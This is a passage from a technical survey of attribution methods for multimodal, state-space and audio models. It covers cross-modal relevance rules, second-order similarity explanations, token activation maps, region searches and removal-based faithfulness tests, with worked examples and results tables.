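The encoder mixes information between frames, so attention to an encoder frame is not quite attention to the sound at that time. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025) addresses this by extending SPES to the encoder's outputs. Attention can then be compared with the importance of those outputs as well as with the importance of the original sound.

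For audio language models that answer questions about a recording, some researchers use much larger units. *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* (2025) treats the entire recording as one unit, replaces it with 30 seconds of silence, and checks whether the model still answers correctly. Others look inside the model. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) replaces the hidden state at a single text position, and *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) estimates the contributions of text and audio within Qwen2-Audio-7B. These methods can help show whether and where a model uses the sound, but they don't identify which moment or frequency in the recording mattered.

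## How methods are built for models that combine modalities

Cross-attention models, dual encoders and multimodal language models combine modalities at different points, so each design has its own attribution methods.

### Cross-attention models

The 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues keeps one relevance matrix for each ordered pair of modalities. $R^{tt}$ relates text tokens to each other, and $R^{ii}$ does the same for image tokens. Both start as the identity matrix, because each token at first contains only its own information. $R^{ti}$ has a row for each text token and a column for each image token, and its entries measure how much each image token has contributed to each text token. $R^{ti}$ and its counterpart $R^{it}$ both start at zero.

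The method then goes through the attention layers in order. For each layer, it uses the gradient-weighted attention matrix, with the raw weights $A$ in place of their LRP relevance:

$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big].$$

When text tokens attend to one another, the updates are

$$R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A}R^{tt}, \qquad R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + \bar{A}R^{ti}.$$

The second update is there because text tokens may already carry image information, which self-attention then spreads to other text tokens. When text tokens attend to image tokens, the updates are

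$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar{R}^{tt})^{\top}\bar{A}\,\bar{R}^{ii}, \qquad R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A}R^{it}.$$

The method computes $\bar{R}$ by subtracting the identity matrix from $R$, rescaling each row to sum to 1, and adding the identity back. Gradient weighting makes the accumulated values small, so the identity would outweigh them without the rescaling. The same rules apply with text and image swapped.

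For example, take a classification token and one word as the text, and two image patches. Suppose that a self-attention step in the text and then a cross-attention step from text to image have the weights

$$\bar{A}_{\text{self}} = \begin{pmatrix}0.1 & 0.3\\ 0 & 0.2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar{A}_{\text{cross}} = \begin{pmatrix}0.4 & 0\\ 0.1 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The self-attention step changes only $R^{tt}$, since no image information has reached the text yet. Rescaling then gives $\bar{R}^{tt}$:

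$$R^{tt} = \begin{pmatrix}1.1 & 0.3\\ 0 & 1.2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar{R}^{tt} = \begin{pmatrix}1.25 & 0.75\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The image tokens have not attended to one another, so $\bar{R}^{ii}$ is still the identity (counting 0/0 as zero). The cross-attention step gives

$$R^{ti} = \begin{pmatrix}1.25 & 0\\ 0.75 & 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.4 & 0\\ 0.1 & 0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

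$R^{tt}$ doesn't change, because $R^{it}$ is zero. The explanation is the classification token's row, which so far gives patch 1 a score of 0.5 and patch 2 a score of 0. Another self-attention step with the same weights would raise this row to (0.7, 0.3), because the classification token would then receive information from the word, which already includes information from patch 2.

Because of the transpose in the cross-attention rule, only 0.2 of the word's score of 0.5 for patch 1 comes from the word's own attention. The other 0.3 comes from the attention of the classification token, which is odd because that token had drawn on the word but had passed nothing back to it. Chefer and colleagues justify the multiplication by noting that earlier layers have already mixed the tokens within each modality, but this doesn't explain why the classification token's attention should count toward the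 word's score.

Models that join text and image into one sequence need only the first self-attention rule. Object detectors such as DETR, in which a decoder reads an encoded image, need three matrices instead of four because no information flows from the decoder back to the encoder. Each detected object has its own row and so its own map. In all these models the method discards negative values, so it can't show that part of an image counted against the answer.

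### Why similarity needs scores for pairs

A dual encoder's output is a sum of products of image and caption values, so it depends on how patches and words combine. A first-order map can't show which patch matched which word because it gives each patch and each word only one score.

Suppose an image has two patches, a caption has two words, and each encoder adds up the vectors of its patches or words. In case A, the patches are $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ and the words are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. In case B, both patches are $(1,1)$ and both words are $(0.5,0.5)$. The image vector is $(2,2)$ and the caption vector is $(1,1)$ in both cases, so the similarity is 4.

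| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input score of each patch | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient×Input score of each word | 2 | 2 |
| Patch 1 with word 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Patch 1 with word 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Patch 2 with word 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Patch 2 with word 2 | 2 | 1 |

The first-order maps are identical in case A, where each patch matches one word, and case B, where every patch matches every word. First-order maps can also hide a mismatch, because a patch that adds 3 to the similarity through one word and subtracts 3 through another scores zero, the same as an empty patch of sky.

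BiLRP, which Eberle and colleagues introduced in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020), extends LRP to pairs. It passes relevance from pairs of neurons in one layer to pairs in the layer below. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) gives an equivalent formula that is easier to compute:

$$\mathrm{BiLRP} = \sum_k \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x')).$$

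$\Phi_k$ is the $k$-th value of the embedding, and $\otimes$ multiplies every score in one map by every score in the other. In case A, the first embedding value gives patches 1 and 2 scores of 2 and 0, and words 1 and 2 scores of 1 and 0. It therefore contributes 2 to the pair of patch 1 and word 1 and nothing to the other pairs. The second value does the same for the pair of patch 2 and word 2. An embedding of 512 values requires 512 ordinary LRP maps for each input.

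Researchers first used BiLRP on pairs of images and later on pairs of texts. For CLIP, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, extend Integrated Gradients instead. Let $a$ be the image, $b$ the caption, and $r_a$ and $r_b$ their reference inputs, a black image and a sequence of padding tokens. The score of image value $i$ and caption value $j$ is

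$$A_{ij} = (a-r_a)_i\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}J^b_{kj}\Big)(b-r_b)_j.$$

$J^a_{ki}$ is the derivative of the $k$-th embedding value with respect to image value $i$, averaged along the straight line from the reference to the image, and $J^b_{kj}$ is the same for the caption. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) notes that BiLRP also multiplies two tables that relate inputs to embedding values, and differs only in how it computes their entries. Adding up the scores within each patch and word gives one score for each patch-word pair. A user can then select a phrase and see its scores across the image, or select a region and see which words it matched. In CLIP models, Moeller and colleagues found positive scores for matching objects and penalties for mismatches, though matching quality varied greatly between object classes.

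The derivation separates the two averages because neither encoder receives anything from the other, so it does not carry over to cross-attention models. The scores also add up to something other than the similarity itself:

$$\sum_{i,j}A_{ij} = f(a,b) - f(r_a,b) - f(a,r_b) + f(r_a,r_b).$$

Moeller and colleagues treat the last three terms as roughly zero. If they aren't, the sum of the pair scores can be far from the similarity. Suppose a photograph and its caption have a similarity of 0.30, the black image has 0.18 with the caption, the photograph has 0.15 with the padding, and the two references have 0.16 with each other. The pair scores then add up to 0.13, less than half of the similarity.

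### Fitting pair scores from masked inputs

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, need neither gradients nor propagation rules. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random sets of patches and words and records the similarity $\nu(M)$ of whatever remains visible, the set $M$. It then fits a constant, a score for each token and a score for each pair:

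$$\nu(M) \approx e_0 + \sum_{i\in M}e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}.$$

Each token stays visible with probability $p$. The fitted pair scores are weighted Banzhaf interactions, which are related to the Shapley value but treat each token as present independently of the others instead of averaging over the orders in which tokens are added. Baniecki and colleagues prefer them partly because a $p$ above 0.5 keeps most of the input visible. Heavily masked images become unrecognisable and lie far from the training data, a validity problem that Madsen and colleagues raise.

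Masking the image and caption independently also reduces computation, because the method can encode 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions separately and then compare every image with every caption. This gives a million similarities from 2,000 encoder runs, though they contain less information than a million independent ones because the same masked images and captions recur. Nobody knows whether the Shapley weights can be split by modality in this way.

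Unlike BiLRP and the second-order gradients, FIxLIP also scores pairs within a modality, such as two patches that show the same object. The number of pairs grows quickly with input size, reaching 25,425 for 196 patches and 30 text tokens. In practice, Baniecki and colleagues therefore keep only the pairs among the 72 highest-scoring tokens (2,556) or only those that cross modalities (5,880). The first shortcut may leave out a token whose positive and negative interactions cancel, because its score can be too low to make the list.

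To draw an ordinary heatmap, one adds $p$ times a token's pair scores to its own score. In case A above, every token gets $2p$. The four scores add up to the similarity of 4 with $p=0.5$, but to 6.4 with $p=0.8$, so the scores in such a heatmap do not generally add up to the output. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) uses the same scheme for a biomedical version of CLIP.

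### What a map explains in a multimodal language model

A multimodal language model writes many tokens, and changing the image can change all of them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, conclude that tests which hide parts of the image are invalid for such models, because the word being explained may no longer appear. Later methods avoid this problem by choosing one generated token and holding the text before it fixed. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, score that token by its log-probability, given the image and the preceding text, including the prompt. When the image changes, the model only recomputes that token's probability and generates no new text.

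Fixing the text doesn't remove its influence from the map. In an example from Li and colleagues, a caption mentions a plate and then a fork, and the map for "fork" also highlights the plate. Methods that trace the output backwards, through gradients or attention, can reach the image directly or through the position of the earlier word "plate", whose hidden vector contains information from the image even when the text is fixed. This second route does influence the output, so whether it counts as contamination depends on the question. Someone who wants to know which part of the image the model used to identify the fork would want to exclude it.

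### Reading image tokens as words

Token Activation Map (TAM), the method of Li and colleagues, uses neither gradients nor attention. A language model chooses its next token by multiplying the last hidden vector by a weight vector $w_y$ for each token $y$ in its vocabulary. TAM applies the same weights to the final vectors $F^v$ of the image tokens:

$$A_y = \big[F^v w_y\big]_+.$$

A patch gets a high score for "fork" if its vector would make "fork" a likely next word. This measure is indirect because the model never generates text from patch positions.

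Words overlap in this kind of map for a different reason, because some image vectors score highly for both words. In a decoder that attends only backwards, the image tokens come before the answer, so their vectors can't depend on it. The raw map for "fork" would be the same if the model had never written "plate". Li and colleagues found that more closely related words had closer maps, with a correlation between relatedness and distance of −0.16 for random pairs and −0.36 for the most related pairs.

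TAM subtracts this overlap. It averages the maps of all earlier tokens, weighting each by its textual relevance to the current token, to get a map $E$. It then subtracts $sE$ from the current map, choosing the number $s$ by least squares so that $sE$ fits that map as closely as possible. Suppose the raw scores for "fork" are (4, 2, 0) on the fork, the plate and the table, and $E$ is (1, 3, 0). Then $s = 1$ and the difference is (3, −1, 0). Setting negative values to zero leaves only the fork.

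But if an earlier word such as "cutlery" had made $E$ equal to (2, 1, 0), the best multiple would be 2 and nothing would remain. TAM skips earlier copies of the same token, which prevents the most obvious case of this, but it doesn't skip synonyms or words for overlapping objects.

The last step smooths the map with a filter that gives most weight to the middle-ranking values in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood. Li and colleagues combined the maps' overlap with object outlines for nouns and the absence of highlights for words like "and" into one score. On Qwen2-VL-2B, the raw map scored 30.1, subtraction raised this to 33.8, and adding the filter raised it to 39.1. More than half of the gain therefore came from adding the filter, which uses no information about the model. These scores measure plausibility and rest on the assumption that function words have no visual evidence.

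Liang and colleagues keep the readout but argue that an image token's vector mixes information from a wide area, so assigning its score to one cell of a fixed grid breaks an object into fragments. Their method therefore runs the model on the image at three sizes, each of which divides the image among the tokens differently, and averages the three maps for the same word.

Liang and colleagues' method, like TAM, subtracts the maps of earlier words, but with the opposite weighting. TAM gives most weight to earlier words related to the current one, on the grounds that they cause the interference. Liang and colleagues give most weight to earlier words whose predicted next tokens overlap least with the current prediction, because the maps of those words are less likely to contain evidence for the current word.

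On a single view, the opposite weighting raised the combined score from 39.10 to 41.78. This gain came entirely from function words, whose score rose from 68 to 91, while overlap with objects fell from 27.4% to 27.1%. The comparison therefore does little to show which weighting better identifies the evidence for "fork". Averaging over three views raised the overlap with objects to 29.4% and the combined score to 44.45.

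For nouns whose objects had a known outline, the subtraction removed 83% of the map outside the object but also 58% of the map inside it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that earlier maps can contain useful evidence when two words refer to the same region.

### Relevance propagation

Li and colleagues also tested two LRP variants, AttnLRP and CP-LRP, on Qwen2-VL-2B. CP-LRP treats attention weights as constants, as Ali, Schnake and colleagues proposed. Li and colleagues replaced the model's modules with versions that follow the LRP rules, turned off the key-value cache, and passed relevance from the output back to the image tokens.

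On photographs with captions, CP-LRP scored 16.73 and AttnLRP 16.69, well below the raw readout's 30.1. Their overlap with the objects was about 10%, compared with 21% for the readout. The two variants differ mainly in whether they pass relevance through the softmax, which had almost no effect here.

This is weak evidence against LRP for these models. It comes from the inventors of a rival method, and maps that fill an object's outline score higher. A sparse map scores poorly even if the model used only a few patches. Liang and colleagues list the same figures for both variants, so their table does not appear to add an independent test.

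### Searching for the regions that matter

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, use only output probabilities. Their method, EAGLE, divides the image into regions of similar colour and searches for a set $S$ that is both sufficient and necessary for the chosen tokens:

$$F(S) = \sum_t p(y_t \mid S) + \sum_t\big(1 - p(y_t \mid \text{all regions except } S)\big).$$

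Both terms hold the prompt and the earlier text fixed, and the sums can cover a single token, a word or a whole sentence. A greedy search tries every region alone and keeps the best. It then tries each remaining region together with those already kept, adds the best one, and repeats this until it has ranked them all. A region's final score depends on how much $F$ rose when the search added it.

For $n$ regions this takes $\tfrac12 n(n+1)$ evaluations of $F$, or 2,080 for 64 regions. Each evaluation runs the model on two images, one with only $S$ visible and one with $S$ hidden, so the total is about 4,160 model runs.

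Chen and colleagues use the same ranking to judge whether a token depends on the image. Comparing the token's probability with and without the image can be misleading, because the probability may rise and then fall as regions appear. If it goes from 0.3 to 0.9, 0.6 and back to 0.3, the first and last values are equal even though the token responds to the image. EAGLE therefore adds up how far each value lies above the lowest one, here $0 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.9$. A token with a constant probability gets zero, which suggests that the model could predict it from the text alone.

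A greedy search can miss regions that matter only together. Suppose region A alone gives the word "bus" a probability of 0.3, while B and C alone each give 0.2. The search starts with A. If adding either B or C then raises the probability to only 0.4, the search misses the pair B and C, even if together they would have given 0.9.

*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers two better starting points. The first, CoPAIR, merges neighbouring regions into larger groups, tests the groups singly and in pairs, and starts the search from the best combination. The second, TRACE, fixes the number of regions $k$ and samples many sets of that size. It then makes the regions in the highest-scoring sets more likely to be sampled in the next round, and repeats. TRACE can find B and C because it scores them as a set. It returns the best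 set it sampled, which may not be the best one possible, and the user has to choose $k$ beforehand.

Starting greedy search from a TRACE set reduced computation only slightly. For yes-or-no questions about objects in an image, it lowered the number of model runs on Qwen2.5-VL-3B from about 4,150 to 3,980. Stopping after TRACE and using its set as the explanation saves more computation, and took 16 seconds per image on that model.

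Gu and colleagues used such sets to correct answers in which a model had wrongly reported an object. Showing the model only the selected regions corrected 255 of 270 answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 from LLaVA-1.5-7B. Because the search selects regions by their effect on the probability of an answer, and the test counts whether the answer changes, the high success rate shows only that a correcting set usually exists. It does not show that the hidden regions caused the original mistake.

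All these searches also choose among thousands of partly hidden images that may be unlike anything in the training data. Because they select the most extreme responses, they may pick images that the model handles oddly.

### Access and cost

Gradient and attention methods need access to the model's internals, which fast attention code doesn't always provide. Li and colleagues had to rewrite Qwen2-VL's attention function because the standard versions don't return the attention weights. The table lists what each method uses from the model and how many times the model must run to explain one output.

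| Method | What it needs | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-modal relevance rules | attention matrices and their gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| BiLRP | a propagation rule for every layer | 1 backward per embedding value and input |
| Second-order gradients for CLIP | gradients | the same, times the number of steps along the line |
| FIxLIP | similarities of masked inputs | one per masked image and caption |
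| AttnLRP, CP-LRP | a propagation rule for every layer | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| TAM | final image-token vectors, output weights | 1 forward |
| Evidence recomposition | the same as TAM | 3 forward |
| EAGLE | output probabilities | about 4,160 forward for 64 regions |
| TRACE (set only) | output probabilities | a number fixed in advance |

Running the model more times takes longer, but a backward pass uses a lot of memory. To explain a caption from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, EAGLE took 436 seconds and used 17.7 GB, while LLaVA-CAM, a gradient method, took 22 seconds and used 47.2 GB. Part of that memory difference comes from implementation. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Gu and colleagues reduced the memory use of IGOS++, another gradient method, from 93.9 GB to 18.9 GB, compared with 13.4 GB for TRACE.

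## Removal tests: what happens when the highlighted input is taken away

Two attribution methods can give very different maps for the same output, and it's impossible to tell from their derivations alone which map is closer to what the model used. Removal tests are meant to settle this by experiment. If a map is faithful, removing the highest-scoring parts of the input should change the output more than removing the lowest-scoring parts. The test needs no human annotations and works on any model that accepts an altered input.

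### Deletion, insertion and the removal gap

A deletion test starts from the complete input and replaces its parts with a neutral value, a few at a time, in the order of their scores. Recording the output at each step gives a curve. When the most relevant parts go first, the curve should fall quickly and the area under it should be small. When the least relevant parts go first, the curve should stay high for longer. The removal gap, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use to evaluate MambaLRP, is the difference between the two areas:

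$$\Delta A^F = A^F_{\text{least relevant first}} - A^F_{\text{most relevant first}}.$$

For example, suppose an input has four parts that contribute 4, 2, 1 and −3 to the score of a class and do not interact, so the complete input has a score of 4. If an attribution method assigns each part its exact contribution, removing the parts one at a time gives the following outputs.

| Share of the input removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
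|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 4 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Least relevant first | 4 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Each step is 0.25 wide, and the first and last values get half weight. The areas are therefore $0.25\,(2+0-2-3+0) = -0.75$ and $0.25\,(2+7+6+4+0) = 4.75$, and the gap is 5.5. Every other order gives a smaller gap. Swapping the first two parts lowers the gap to 4.5, and reversing the whole order gives −5.5. The average gap over random orders is zero.

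Only the order of the scores affects the result. A method that gave the first part a score of 400 instead of 4 would also get 5.5. A removal test therefore can't show whether the sizes of the scores are right, and a map can violate conservation without getting a worse result.

How negative scores are ranked greatly affects the result. Kakati and Puhan rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores, so a pixel that strongly counts against the class ranks as high as one that strongly supports it. In the example, this moves the part scored −3 to second place. The two curves become (4, 0, 3, 1, 0) and (4, 3, 1, 4, 0), and the gap drops from 5.5 to 1, even though the scores are still exactly right.

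Insertion starts with everything removed and restores the parts in order. Restoring the most relevant parts first produces the same four-part inputs as removing the least relevant parts first, but in reverse, so insertion adds no information over the full range. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report only deletion for this reason. The two tests differ if they stop early or use different replacement values.

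### The objection that altered inputs are unfamiliar

A classifier trained on ordinary photographs has probably never seen one with half of its pixels replaced by a uniform colour. Its output may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the evidence for the class is gone, and the curve of output against pixels removed looks the same in both cases.

One reply is to use both removal orders, as the removal gap does. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues take this idea from Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff's *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (2024). If each removed part in the four-part example lowered the output by a further 0.5 only because the input looked less natural, both areas would fall by 1 and the gap would stay at 5.5.

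This works only if the damage depends on how much of the input is missing and not on which part. If covering the first part alone adds 2 to the damage, perhaps because it leaves a hole in the middle of the picture, the gap rises to 7. This often happens with real maps, because the most relevant pixels tend to lie together on an object and the least relevant ones are spread over the background.

Another reply is to remove the highest-scoring parts from the data and train a new classifier on what is left. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed this remove-and-retrain test in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Because the new classifier is trained on inputs with gaps, a fall in accuracy means that useful information has gone.

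If a new classifier is trained after the removal, the test measures what information remains in the data, which may differ from what the original classifier used. Suppose that every recording labelled "dog" contains both barking and panting, and that the original classifier uses only the barking. A correct map highlights the barking. Once the barking is removed, the new classifier can learn to use the panting and be just as accurate, so the correct map fails the test. The new classifier may also learn to recognise a bark from the shape of the gap left by its removal.

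The remaining option is to prepare the original model for missing input. Madsen and colleagues do this for text with Steerling-8B, a language model trained to fill in hidden tokens. Training hides each token with probability $t$, which ranges from 0 (all text visible) to 1 (none visible). The model thus learns a representation of "no information at this position", so hiding a token later is not unfamiliar to it.

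This is the most direct answer, but it applies only to models that saw masked inputs in training, such as Steerling-8B and the speech recognisers that Fucci and colleagues explained with SPES. A removal test also takes out exactly the words that matter most and leaves all the others, which random masking rarely does. The model has therefore seen few texts like these in training, even if it has seen many with the same number of words masked.

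### State-space models

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba language models of three sizes, from 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on four text-classification datasets. They also used Vim-S, the small Vision Mamba, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. For images, they replaced 10% of the pixels at a time with the mean colour and recorded the score of the predicted class.

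The table shows selected removal gaps. SST-2 contains film reviews labelled positive or negative, and Medical BIOS contains short biographies of people in five medical occupations. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. "Basic LRP" has a special rule for normalisation layers but none of MambaLRP's three corrections.

| Method | SST-2, 2.8B | Medical BIOS, 130M | Medical BIOS, 2.8B | ImageNet, Vim-S |
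|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.007 | 0.044 | −0.037 | −0.001 |
| Gradient×Input | −0.043 | 0.200 | −1.434 | −0.018 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.675 | 1.661 | −1.908 | 0.209 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.322 | 1.296 | 1.937 | 1.217 |
| Attention rollout | 0.452 | 2.228 | 2.241 | 2.427 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.341 | 3.126 | 5.326 | 2.676 |
| Basic LRP | 0.820 | 2.217 | 5.305 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 3.906 | 7.083 | 4.715 |

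MambaLRP has the largest gap in every column, with a wide lead on ImageNet. The order below it varies by dataset, with Mamba-Attribution well ahead of rollout on the biographies but behind it on the film reviews. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the original code for both of these methods on Vim-S, but wrote their own versions for the language models because no code existed. The ImageNet column is therefore the fairer comparison with those two methods.

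On the biographies, SmoothGrad's gap falls from 1.661 on the smallest model to −1.908 on the largest. A clearly negative gap is worse than a random order. It means the method tends to rank words backwards, so removing its "most relevant" words does less harm than removing its "least relevant" ones.

On ImageNet, rollout's gap is only about 10% smaller than Mamba-Attribution's, even though rollout's maps ignore the class. The test measures only the predicted class, so for a photograph with one main object, a map that finds the object will do well even if it isn't class-specific. Rollout would do worse on a test that also removed pixels relevant to a second class.

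Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left out MambaLRP's corrections one at a time to see which mattered. They also tried freezing the output gate instead of treating half of the product as constant.

| Version of MambaLRP | SST-2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU rule | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the gate rule | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate frozen instead | 1.577 | 3.592 |
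| Without the recurrence rule | 0.577 | 0.144 |

Dropping the recurrence rule, which treats the selection parameters as constants, removes nearly all of the gap on ImageNet. This is strong evidence that the gradient through those parameters makes the ranking worse. But the rules also depend on each other. Basic LRP, which uses none of the three rules, scored 2.548 on the same model, so using the SiLU and gate rules without the recurrence rule is apparently worse than using no rules.

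The gate results don't fit the conservation argument very well. The version without a gate rule doubles the relevance at every gate, yet it has a larger gap on both datasets than the version with a frozen gate, which conserves relevance. In this test, preserving the gradient's direction seems to have mattered more than preserving total relevance.

The 4.715 is also the highest score among eight versions that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared, which differed in where they applied the convolution rule with the parameter $\gamma$. The lowest score was 4.196, so the choice of version can't explain the lead over other methods, but it does make the exact figure somewhat favourable.

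Kakati and Puhan guarded against this problem in their tests of MambaLIFT. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs to choose $\gamma$ and the reference input, then fixed these settings and computed the final scores on another 1,000. They chose the settings on VMamba-T only, so the results on VMamba-B are a further check. As before, they replaced removed pixels with the mean colour.

| Method | VMamba-T | VMamba-B |
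|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean-colour reference | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Basic LRP | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| Integrated Gradients, four noise references | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| MambaLIFT, four noise references | 4.16 | 3.81 |

The 95% interval for MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP runs from 0.22 to 0.35 on VMamba-T and from 0.03 to 0.16 on VMamba-B. On VMamba-B, the larger model, the lead comes entirely from MambaLIFT being better at finding the most relevant pixels, as shown by its smaller area under the curve when those were removed first (3.85 against 4.00). It was slightly worse at finding the least relevant pixels, with a smaller area than MambaLRP when those were removed first (7.66 against 7.72).

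MambaLIFT's lead also depends on how the test removes pixels. Kakati and Puhan repeated the test, replacing the removed pixels with a blurred copy of the photograph, which keeps rough shapes and colours. On VMamba-T, MambaLIFT then met only their criterion for being no worse than MambaLRP. The interval still lay just above zero, from 0.003 to 0.118, but they also required a significant rank test to claim superiority. On VMamba-B, the two methods were statistically equivalent.

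Neither replacement is clearly better. Mean colour removes more of the information than blurring does, but it makes the images look less natural. The evidence that blurring leaves behind shrinks the difference between good and bad maps.

The reference input matters even more than the replacement. Changing it raised Integrated Gradients' score on VMamba-T from 0.42 to 2.54 in the same test. Averaging over four noise images accounts for some of this gain, since averages are less noisy, but probably not most of it, because a single blurred reference raised the score from 0.32 to 2.11 on the images used for choosing settings.

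Integrated Gradients did worst with the mean-colour reference, even though the test gives removed pixels that same colour. A low score for Integrated Gradients in a comparison that uses only one reference may therefore reflect a poor choice of reference. The 1.217 on Vim-S could be an example.

The same images show how little separates MambaLIFT from MambaLRP once both have good settings.

| $\gamma$ | MambaLIFT, mean-colour reference | MambaLIFT, blurred reference | MambaLIFT, four noise references | MambaLRP |
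|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.05 | 2.76 | 2.79 | 1.89 |
| 0.15 | 3.75 | 3.74 | 4.10 | 3.79 |
| 0.25 | 3.82 | 3.71 | 4.07 | 3.85 |
| 0.30 | 3.83 | 3.66 | 4.07 | 3.84 |

With the mean-colour or blurred reference, MambaLIFT's best score is slightly below MambaLRP's. Only the version that averages four maps is ahead, so the result is weak evidence that propagating relevance through the selection parameters gives a more faithful ranking. The averaged version is also much slower. It took 8.7 seconds per image on VMamba-T, or 3.2 seconds when it processed the four references together, compared with 0.06 seconds for MambaLRP. Part of that difference comes from MambaLIFT's higher numerical precision.

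The convolution parameter $\gamma$ has a much larger effect on VMamba-T than on Vim-S. Raising it from 0 to 0.15 doubles MambaLRP's gap on VMamba-T, while using the rule in the convolutions of Vim-S raises the gap only from 4.684 to 4.715. The two networks use different kinds of convolution, so a setting's effect on one Mamba model may not carry over to another.

### Audio classifiers

Paissan and colleagues evaluate L-MAC with five measures that apply the map to the recording as a mask, instead of removing parts step by step. Let $f(X)$ be the classifier's confidence in its original decision for spectrogram $X$, and let $M$ be the mask. The selected part of the sound is $M\odot X$ and the remainder is $(1-M)\odot X$.

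| Measure | Definition, averaged over recordings | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase | percentage of recordings with $f(M\odot X) > f(X)$ | higher |
| Average drop | $\max(0,\, f(X)-f(M\odot X))\,/\,f(X)$, in per cent | lower |
| Average gain | $\max(0,\, f(M\odot X)-f(X))\,/\,(1-f(X))$, in per cent | higher |
| Faithfulness on spectrograms | $f(X)-f((1-M)\odot X)$ | higher |
| Input fidelity | share of recordings where $M\odot X$ gets the same class as $X$ | higher |

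Suppose the classifier's confidence is 0.8 for one recording and 0.5 for another. Given only the selected parts, its confidence is 0.9 and 0.4, and given only the remainders, it is 0.2 and 0.3. Keeping only the selected part raised confidence for one of the two recordings, so the average increase is 50%. The average drop is $(0+20)/2 = 10\%$, the average gain is $(50+0)/2 = 25\%$, and faithfulness on spectrograms is $(0.6+0.2)/2 = 0.4$.

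Paissan and colleagues trained a convolutional classifier on ESC-50, a dataset with 50 classes of environmental sound, and added background noise. On test recordings of the same kind, the classifier's confidence increased for 36% of L-MAC's masks, compared with 8.5% for Grad-CAM and at most 1.6% for Listen to Interpret. It increased for at most 0.25% with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

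They also mixed the test recordings with speech. For that experiment, they reported the average mask value and the scores of a mask that selects the whole recording.

| Method | Average increase | Average drop | Average gain | Faithfulness | Input fidelity | Average mask value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.87 | 26.00 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.37 | 25.70 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
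| Listen to Interpret | 1.75 | 29.49 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Grad-CAM | 20.37 | 13.49 | 2.63 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| L-MAC | 70.75 | 2.73 | 39.64 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Everything selected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 1 | 1 |

A mask that selects the whole recording gets the best possible average drop and input fidelity, and the highest faithfulness in the table, but it explains nothing. These three measures therefore mean little unless the size of the mask is also known. L-MAC's result is impressive because it comes close to the whole recording's faithfulness with an average mask value of 0.05.

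The comparison with gradient methods is less fair than a removal gap would be. A gradient map is meant to rank cells, not to scale the sound in them. Multiplying the spectrogram by a map with an average value of 0.02 leaves very little sound, even if the ranking is good, whereas a removal test based only on the ranking would treat faint and strong maps alike. Grad-CAM, whose maps are broad and smooth, does far better than the other gradient methods, which suggests that the form of the map accounts for part of the difference.

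Another problem with average increase and average gain is that a mask scores well by making the classifier more confident than it was about the original recording, which it can do by filtering out noise. When Paissan and colleagues added white noise, the classifier's accuracy was only 39%, but L-MAC's average increase was 84%, higher than with speech. Removing the noise shows what the classifier responds to in a clean recording, but not necessarily what led to its original decision, which it made with the noise present.

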